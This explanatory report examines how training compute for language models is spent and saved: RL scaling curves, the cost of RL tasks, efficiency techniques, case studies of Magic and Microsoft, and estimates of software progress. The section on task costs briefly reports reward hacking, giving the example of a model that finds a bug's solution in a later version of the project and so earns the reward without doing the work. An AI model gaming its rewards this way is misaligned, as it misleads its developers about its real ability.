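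Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often a more efficient way to improve results than extra RL, but it doesn't trust the 10,000-fold figure. The figure depends on slopes estimated from a few data points, and better methods can make the slope steeper. One newer RL method produced a slope more than twice as steep as a common older method's, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold. Ord's millionfold figure is even less reliable, because it combines this slope with another rough estimate.

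### What the measured curves look like

The newer method comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing RL. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they had it make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

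**pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

R is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling the model approaches, C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness. B was about 2 for their best method in one comparison. At that value, a model makes 90% of its possible gain by three times M and 99% by ten times M. Using a hundred times M would add less than 1% more.

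The formula predicted the largest run well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the curve. Doubling the compute is a modest test, though, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Changing the model, the set of problems or the training method can move the ceiling. In one experiment, the chips generating attempts and the chips learning from them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same fix made little difference once the 8-billion-parameter model had the study's other improvements. Allowing longer attempts slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in longer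 ones, so a developer has to run fairly long experiments to find out which method to scale.

Reports from 2026 often describe a straight line instead, with each tenfold increase in RL compute producing the same gain. Meta found this for Muse Spark, which also improved steadily on tasks it was not trained on. Performance may still reach a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run with only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems levelled off. Both shapes predicted mathematics scores better than programming or planning scores.

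Microsoft AI reports even longer sustained improvement, over thousands of RL steps, starting from a base model trained on no examples of step-by-step reasoning. The finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME. But this improvement doesn't cleanly measure the effect of more RL on one model, because Microsoft switched to newer base models along the way and restarted after several crashes. Each time, it trained a fresh model on about a million successful attempts from the earlier run and continued RL from there.

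### Whether a stronger base model helps

A model can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, but one that succeeds in 0.1% has only a 12% chance. Making more attempts helps, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off at a point that depends on the base model and the difficulty of the problems.

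In Khatri's experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in a more controlled test, on chess, that models with lower pretraining loss do better after RL. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on puzzles. The models' ranking by pretraining loss matched their ranking by performance after RL almost perfectly, and the match got closer as RL compute increased. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

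Under the law fitted to chess, the best share of compute for RL rises with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Whether RL can make up for a weak base model depends on whether it teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. In the chess experiments, it did some of both. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Cheng's team found that RL usually improved their models' first-attempt success on mathematics problems but reduced the number of problems the models could solve in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with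 one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

### What the tasks cost

RL also needs tasks that software can score reliably. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, found that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, with rare ones reaching $20,000. Many tasks also need an environment, such as a working copy of a website or an office program. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost several million dollars. OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

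A faulty task can waste more money in compute than the task itself cost. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer would soon use on each task. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. They concluded that developers should spend thousands of dollars making each task. Their company sells such tasks. A developer's own cost per token is also presumably lower than the price it charges customers, but the argument holds at lower prices too, since even $500 of compute is a lot to spend on a faulty $200 task.

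The most common fault in reinforcement learning tasks is that the model can earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution in a later version of the same software project. People who build tasks told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and that quality control limits how quickly they can expand.

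Microsoft made many of its programming tasks automatically from public GitHub data. It started with 102 million proposed code changes and kept the 4.87 million that came with tests and a description of the problem. An AI agent then built a working copy of each project, and software kept only the tasks whose tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. This method replaces much of the human labour with compute, but it works only where people have already recorded a problem, a solution and a way to check it.

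Even at the highest reported spending, tasks cost much less than compute. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Tasks are a heavier burden for small developers, because a task costs the same whatever the model's size. A small developer can buy tasks without exclusive rights for a quarter to a fifth of the exclusive price, but then its competitors can buy them too.

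## Techniques that lower the compute a training run needs

Small developers can't do much about the price of RL tasks, but they can look for ways to train with less compute. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million.

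The figure covered only the final run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. It's believable as the cost of a final run. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to an Nvidia article on training it, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and developers have since used much less.

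These techniques save money either by reaching the same loss with fewer operations or by getting chips to do the operations faster. Published comparisons of training compute usually count operations, so they don't include savings from speed.

### Fewer operations for the same loss

A mixture-of-experts layer saves compute by sending each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses every parameter for every token. Microsoft AI built MAI-Base-1, the base model for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, with 512 experts in each such layer, and each token goes through eight of them. This design lets the model store far more information than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token.

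People often overstate this saving, which should be measured against a dense model that performs equally well. V4 Pro uses about one thirty-third of its parameters for each token, but the saving is less than 33-fold because a dense model with the same 1.6 trillion parameters would perform better. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, puts the saving at about sevenfold for models that send each token through 3.5% of their experts.

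Adding more experts brings smaller and smaller gains. Microsoft AI found that a model with 256 experts would need 1.19 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one with 512, when both use eight experts per token. It would need 1.35 times as much to match a model with 1,024, so the second doubling improved compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.14. Microsoft stopped at 512 to keep the model efficient to train and run.

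Limiting how far back attention reaches also reduces compute. A standard attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so its compute per token grows with the length of the text. In MAI-Base-1, five of every six attention layers compare each token with only the previous 512. Microsoft pretrained the model on sequences of 16,384 tokens, where six standard layers would make about 49,000 comparisons per token on average, while Microsoft's arrangement makes under 11,000. On sequences of 262,144 tokens, the reduction is nearly sixfold. These comparisons are a minority of pretraining compute, so reducing them lowers the run's total only a little, but they matter more in RL, where a single attempt can run to 100,000 tokens.

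The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change according to that parameter's recent history. A newer optimizer called Muon treats a layer's parameters as one grid and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong patterns in the data don't dominate many weaker ones. A better optimizer saves compute because the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, while the work per token hardly changes. Muon needs the whole grid at once, but developers usually spread it over many chips. Microsoft switched from AdamW to Muon for its next model, MAI-Base-2, and had to adapt Muon to limit the traffic between chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

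Better data also lowers the compute a training run needs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the craft of training models as "not wasting any of your flops on unnecessary tokens" in an interview for *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025). For MAI-Base-1, his team removed exact copies, near-copies and pages that websites had generated from a single template. The team also thinned out differently worded documents with nearly the same content, such as thousands of solutions to the same programming exercise. Then it decided how much of each kind of text to use.

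| Kind of text | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.3 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 |

Microsoft repeated its best mathematics data more than five times and did not use nearly half of its web text. This approach saves compute only on the subjects a developer prioritizes. In the score Microsoft used to choose the mixture, coding had half the weight and multilingual text a twentieth, so the model learns code with little compute but learns other languages less well.

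Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training data, for example by turning a messy web page into a clear explanation or by producing several versions of a good document. This moves some of the compute from the training run to the model that does the rewriting. Microsoft avoided this for MAI-Base-1 and let language models only delete text. It may use generated text later, since its announcement of an inference chip, reposted in E-ChannelNews' *Maia 200*, lists synthetic data for its next models among the chip's uses.

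### Faster operations

Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and chips can process more of them at once. Microsoft's Maia 200 performs over 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about twice its 8-bit rate, but Microsoft designed that chip for inference. Low precision is harder to use in training, because coarse rounding can erase the tiny adjustments to the parameters.

For that reason, developers mix formats. Training consists mainly of three equally large calculations: making the prediction, tracing the error back through the layers, and working out how each parameter should change. In MAI-Base-1's run, the chips made predictions and traced errors in 8-bit numbers but worked out the parameter changes in 16-bit numbers. They used 32 bits for the most sensitive steps, such as adding up those changes. If 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, two of the three calculations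 take half the time, so the run is at most 1.5 times faster.

Chips spend much of a training run waiting. MAI-Base-1's run reached about 20% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed. Mixture of experts adds to the waiting because the experts are on different chips. Each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to its experts and collect the results. Nvidia explains that adding chips stops helping once this traffic takes longer than the computation.

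Better software can recover some of the lost time. Nvidia reports that six months of improvements to its own software made training a model of V3's design 1.5 times faster on the same chips. JAX, another training framework, became nearly ten times faster but still reached only about 62% of the speed of Nvidia's software, so a large improvement may just reflect a poor starting point.

### Which savings multiply

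The cost of a run is

**cost = operations needed × time per operation × price of chip time**

A saving in one of these factors therefore multiplies with a saving in another, as long as the two don't interfere. Savings within a factor can multiply too. Microsoft AI made four fixes to the software for an early version of its model, with speedups of 1.10, 1.06, 1.03 and 1.03. Their product is 1.24, close to the 1.22-fold rise in utilisation, from 18% to 22%.

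Other changes work against each other. Microsoft's third version needed 1.40 times less compute than its second to reach the same loss, with the same 22% utilisation. The fourth version had many more experts, and its advantage over the second rose to 1.69. But its smaller experts gave each chip less work at a time, and utilisation fell to 16%. Measured in chip time, the advantage was only 1.69 × 16 / 22, or about 1.23, so the fourth version was slower than the third to reach the same loss. Microsoft then raised utilisation to 20%, which increased the advantage to about 1.54.

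Some techniques overlap because they do the same job. Microsoft tested a design with experts in every layer and found it 0.94 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1's layout. Adding a shared expert, which processes every token, raised that to 1.03 times. MAI-Base-1 alternates expert layers with ordinary dense layers, which already process every token, so a shared expert added little or nothing there. Multiplying the gain from dense layers by the gain from a shared expert would therefore count the same benefit twice.

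The best combination also depends on the software. The design with a shared expert needed slightly fewer operations than the MAI-Base-1 design but was only 0.82 times as efficient in training time, so Microsoft rejected it. For MAI-Base-2, engineers raised the utilisation of the expert layers from 24% to 35%, which made it practical to put experts in every layer.

### Testing a change on a ladder of small models

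Testing every idea with a full-size run would be too expensive, so developers test changes on small models and extrapolate. Microsoft AI calls its set of models a scaling ladder. They range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and the largest has about as many as MAI-Base-1. The models have the same proportions, and within any one test they are trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

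The team first trains several sizes with the current design and fits a curve to their losses, of the form

**loss = A × compute^−α + E**

where E is the floor. It then trains the same sizes with one change, such as a different number of experts. For each changed model, the curve gives the compute that the old design would have needed to reach the same loss, and the team calculates

**efficiency gain = compute the old design would need / compute the changed model used**

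A gain of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute. The trend across model sizes matters more than any single number, because many improvements shrink as models grow. If the gain persists, the change becomes part of the standard design, which is the baseline for the next test.

Microsoft measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text instead of ordinary exams. The collections include its own unpublished code and worked solutions it commissioned from experts. Small models get most exam questions wrong, and may fail only because they don't understand the multiple-choice format, but their loss on good text improves smoothly. Measuring loss also takes much less compute than having a model write out long answers.

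The tests take little compute. Microsoft compared its layouts at four model sizes, from 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. Training all four models at 150 tokens per active parameter, which is in the middle of the range Microsoft uses for design tests, takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 1/700 of the compute for MAI-Base-1.

But the ranking from a ladder can reverse at larger scale. For an earlier model, Microsoft compared a training mixture heavy in science with one that was about half code. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on scientific text, as expected. The team then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. Partway through, the code-heavy model overtook the science-heavy one on scientific text and stayed ahead.

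Microsoft suspects the problem came from two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other. A small model could still learn from the repetition, but a larger one soon learned all it could from it. Discovering this took two runs of about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. The team later capped repetition at eight passes, paid more attention to how each mixture's results changed with size, and tested its finalists with 2.8 times as much compute as before. After these changes, the best mixture remained the best at larger scale.

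Magic had the same experience with model design, finding that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It also found that it could remove some features that most language models have without harming large models. Because small tests can mislead, developers with little money are at a disadvantage, since they can least afford larger ones.

### Magic's half-million-dollar run

Magic's V5 recipe, from September 2026, is the most extreme published example of low-compute pretraining. Using 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took, Magic matched the loss of V4 Pro's base model on private code and nearly matched it on recent research papers. Magic measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently.

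The table shows the compute the other developers used divided by the compute Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss. Nemotron 3 Ultra is Nvidia's open-weight model.

| Held-out text | Saving against V4 Pro | Saving against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45× | 35× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 69× |
| Physics papers | 29× | 24× |
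| Mathematics papers | 21× | 22× |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 127× | 15× |

Magic credits tens of changes to the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data. Their gains multiplied, so thirty changes worth 14% each would be enough for a factor of 50. By Magic's own count, the recipe improved 505-fold from late 2024, but the first 6- to 24-fold of that only brought it level with the open-weight models. The recipe improved 24-fold between July and September 2026. Magic hasn't published a breakdown, so other developers can't easily copy the recipe.

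DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on nearly three times as much data per active parameter as Nesov thinks ideal, but this explains very little of the 50-fold saving. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra data wasted only about a tenth of DeepSeek's compute.

Specialisation explains more of Magic's advantage. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, so it gave less priority to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about well-known people, while DeepSeek spent compute on a broader range of subjects. Magic tested 167 areas of knowledge and found that its advantage varied widely. On some general knowledge, the factor was below 1, meaning that Magic's recipe would need more compute than the best open-weight model.

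Magic's lead is also smaller against newer models. Magic estimates that, compared with Kimi K2, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot was 2.5 times as efficient and Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient. Magic's 31-fold saving on code against Kimi K2 would therefore fall to about ninefold against Muse Spark, if Meta's gain applies equally to code. The leading American companies don't release their base models, so Magic couldn't compare its recipe with theirs.

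Loss is worth taking seriously, partly because OpenAI uses it as its main measure of base models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's own test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that this measure leaves out post-training, which matters at least as much as pre-training. In OpenAI's chart, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

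On Magic's mathematics test, too, a base model's loss did not reliably predict the finished model's score. After a short round of RL with reasoning limited to 16,000 tokens, the $4 million model beat the finished V4 Pro but scored 72% against GPT-6 Astra's 100%. The $0.5 million model, which had matched V4 Pro's base model, scored 31%, less than half the finished V4 Pro's score. Nvidia's base model had a slightly higher loss than V4 Pro's on code and papers in Magic's charts but a clearly lower one on worked mathematics solutions, yet Nvidia's finished model scored 27%.

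The jump from 31% to 72% is also good evidence that pretraining compute still matters with an efficient recipe. Ten times the compute lowered the loss on worked mathematics solutions by only 9% but more than doubled the score. The larger model may also have received more RL, since Magic measured RL compute as a share of each model's pretraining compute.

Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the half-million dollars leaves out the cost of earlier work. Before V5, Magic made three other large runs, which together took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 41 times as much as the run that matched V4 Pro's base. At the price per FLOP of its V5 runs, those three would have cost $16–20 million, not counting small experiments or salaries. That is still very cheap by industry standards. But Magic doesn't treat a low budget as the goal. It wrote that it doesn't have 100,000 chips "yet" and won't stop scaling, and its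 next step is to scale up RL on long tasks.

### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

Microsoft had far more money but also found large savings. It pretrained MAI-Base-2 in August and September 2026, using 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Le Monde Informatique reports that it needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less compute than V4 Pro's base model for comparable results, depending on the test, so the often-quoted figure of a twelfth is Microsoft's best case. Its efficiency was 6.3 to 12.7 times that of its predecessor, MAI-Base-1.

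The run itself was not small. If the chips reached 20% of their 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, as they did for MAI-Base-1, the total was

16,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 3.3 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about four times MAI-Base-1's compute, 2.7 times V4 Pro's and slightly more than GPT-4's. It would cost around $65–80 million at Magic's prices. Better utilisation would make the total higher. Four times the compute with 6.3 to 12.7 times the efficiency gives roughly 26 to 53 times MAI-Base-1's effective compute, and most of that increase came from better methods.

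The result is a strong base model, but how it compares with the best is uncertain. Microsoft compared it only with open-weight models, on internal tests, according to Exame (2026). Microsoft's previous model, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reason for caution. Its base version, MAI-Base-1, had a lower loss than the base model of DeepSeek's V3.2 on all four tests Microsoft published, but the finished model was only about level with V3.2 on public benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026*.

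MAI-Base-2 then went through a long stage of RL, for which Microsoft built software that can keep thousands of chips working for weeks or months. According to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*, Microsoft said in November that the model had passed Claude Opus 4.8 on Microsoft's own combination of reasoning tests and would pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-6 Astra by then, so Microsoft was still catching up.

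Microsoft's efficiency gains have not led it to use less compute either. Microsoft forecasts a thousandfold rise in frontier compute, and Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, expects it to take only three years. That is tenfold a year, more than twice as fast as Nesov projects for the largest pretraining runs. By Microsoft's own efficiency figures, it could have matched V4 Pro's base model with 0.8 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used 11 to 33 times as much because it wanted a better model.

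## How fast the required compute falls, and whether that replaces scale

Magic and Microsoft each measured how much one company's methods had improved. Other researchers have tried to measure improvement across the whole field, which they call software progress. It is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. If a capability took 10²⁶ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁵ this year, software progress is tenfold a year.

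A developer can use this gain to train a better model instead of making its run smaller. If it uses 10²⁶ FLOP again, it gets a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP with last year's methods. Effective compute is a run's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so this run's effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year and software progress is threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Most researchers agree that software progress is fast, but their estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

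### Lines through models of equal capability

The simplest method is to choose a test score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It reports that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year using the median across score levels, and about 60-fold using an average weighted by judgment.

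Two of Alibaba's models illustrate such a pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But Alibaba also moved part of the computation from training to inference. The newer model reasons at length before answering, so it costs more to run even though its price per token is similar.

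The lines are usually fitted to only a few models, which can give absurd results. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies progress of 5¹², or 240 million-fold, a year. But xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 4's level of performance. MIRI's headline figures depend less on individual models. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two other models that used a lot of compute, lowers its average from 57-fold to 44-fold and doesn't change the median.

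### Fitted statistical models

The other method fits one formula to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods, and enough data was found for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models. Their average k was 0.168. Using this value to calculate b for every other model showed that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute each year, so software progress was about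 sixfold a year.

The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the improvement came from better methods and the rest from extra compute.

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12, and nobody knows why they differ so much. In the formula, a lower k means that compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more. Software progress is therefore estimated at fourfold a year with the Llama 2 value and 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 value.

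### Whitfill's objection

The best-known estimate, that the required compute falls threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study that Ho also led. It fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to models from 2012 to 2023, and assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others and take this into account when deciding how much data and compute to use.

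This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula counts improvements from the methods as effects of the data, and so underestimates software progress. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the formula underestimates the effect of data, attributes the improvement to the passage of time, and overestimates software progress. In one of Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of these patterns he assumed.

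He also found a hint that the 2024 estimate was too high. In controlled experiments, the loss from limited data shrinks as data^−0.37, but the 2024 study's fit gave an exponent of only 0.04. The formula for the rate of progress divides by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce "threefold a year" to about 13% a year, since 3^(1/9) is about 1.13. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data. Even so, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

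### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

MIRI measured how quickly developers could reproduce an existing capability. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's publications and train on its models' outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. The 2025 study tried to exclude distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. The leader has no better model to copy, so a 60-fold annual drop in the compute needed to catch up doesn't mean that its own methods improve 60-fold a year.

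The 2024 study also ended before reasoning models appeared, and none of the estimates fully covers post-training. Ho tries to allow for it in a best guess of tenfold. But developers increasingly train models to do well on the kinds of questions in popular tests, which makes recent progress look faster than it is. As a rough check, Ho compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a much later model that used about the same compute and scored far higher on the MMLU exam. That comparison implies that the required compute falls only two- to fivefold a year.

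A tenfold yearly fall in the required compute is a reasonable guess for matching a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. There is much less evidence for such a high rate at the frontier.

### Better data or better algorithms

DeepSeek's V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2. If methods had become ten times more efficient each year, the total gain would be about a millionfold, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could explain a gain that large.

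The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write examples, and one supplier, Surge AI, has revenue of about $1 billion. Ho thinks synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of the case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

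Millidge proposed testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran this test for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast). They combined a published training recipe from each year, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with a public text dataset from each year, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. In their largest runs, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

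Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. This gap is hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's finding that the two kinds of improvement barely interact, and it suggests that the individual numbers are rough.

The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 probably used about 100 million times more. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Better recipes also keep very large runs from failing, which the experiment could not measure. The experiment supports Millidge for small models but doesn't settle the question for frontier ones.

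*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, examines nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this, better data for 8-fold, better learning algorithms for 5-fold and better use of the chips for 2.5-fold. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

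The same essay questions a much higher estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. That rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. The essay says some of this is probably double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but it only restores the full benefit of the extra chips, which the compute figures already include. Amodei may also have meant only the current rate, since he put the 2020 rate at 1.68-fold a year.

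### Gains that grow with scale

A few inventions could also explain large efficiency gains, because some save a larger share of the compute in bigger runs. Their measured benefit grows as runs grow, even if nobody improves them further.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most changes made little difference, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

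Unlike the other changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved proportionally more compute at lower losses. The LSTM, the usual language model before 2017, reads text in order and carries forward a running memory. The Transformer, the design behind today's models, uses attention instead. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and the gap was still widening.

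The MIT team extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would reduce the required compute by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data would reduce it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together by about 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over about a decade would be only around 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

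The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extrapolated the trend more than 100,000-fold. The largest runs of 2026 are probably about 100,000 times larger than the scale it extrapolated to. A small error in a slope produces a large error over that range, and the team warns that its multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's slope. The work also stops at 2023 and did not test data or RL.

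If the pattern holds, though, developers with small budgets have gained less from software progress than those with large ones. That would weaken the argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by some of the same researchers, which assumed the same 2.8-fold yearly gain for both groups.

It also means that a fast rate in the past doesn't guarantee any progress in the future. If a developer trained larger Transformers every year without changing the design, its efficiency would improve relative to LSTMs but not relative to its own earlier models. The measured improvement would stop if the training runs stopped growing.

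Scale can't explain all of the improvement in AI models. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Magic's large savings in a run half the size of GPT-3's also suggest that some gains don't require a bigger run.

### A developer with 1% of the leader's compute

Suppose a developer can afford 1% of the compute in the leader's current run. To match today's best model, it needs methods that are 100 times as efficient. If efficiency improves s-fold a year and the developer's compute stays the same, this takes

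**years = ln 100 / ln s**

Meanwhile, the leader's runs grow fivefold a year. The last column shows how long the small developer would take if its compute grew at the same rate.

| Software progress per year | Years to match today's best model | Growth of the leader's runs by then | Years if the follower's compute grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 850× | 1.7 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 25× | 1.2 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 6× | 0.8 |

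If the required compute falls tenfold a year, the small developer can match today's best model after two years, at a much lower cost. By then, the leader's run is more expensive and uses 25 times as much compute as today's and 2,500 times as much as the small developer's. The leader can use the better methods too, so its advantage in effective compute grows from 100-fold to at least 2,500-fold.

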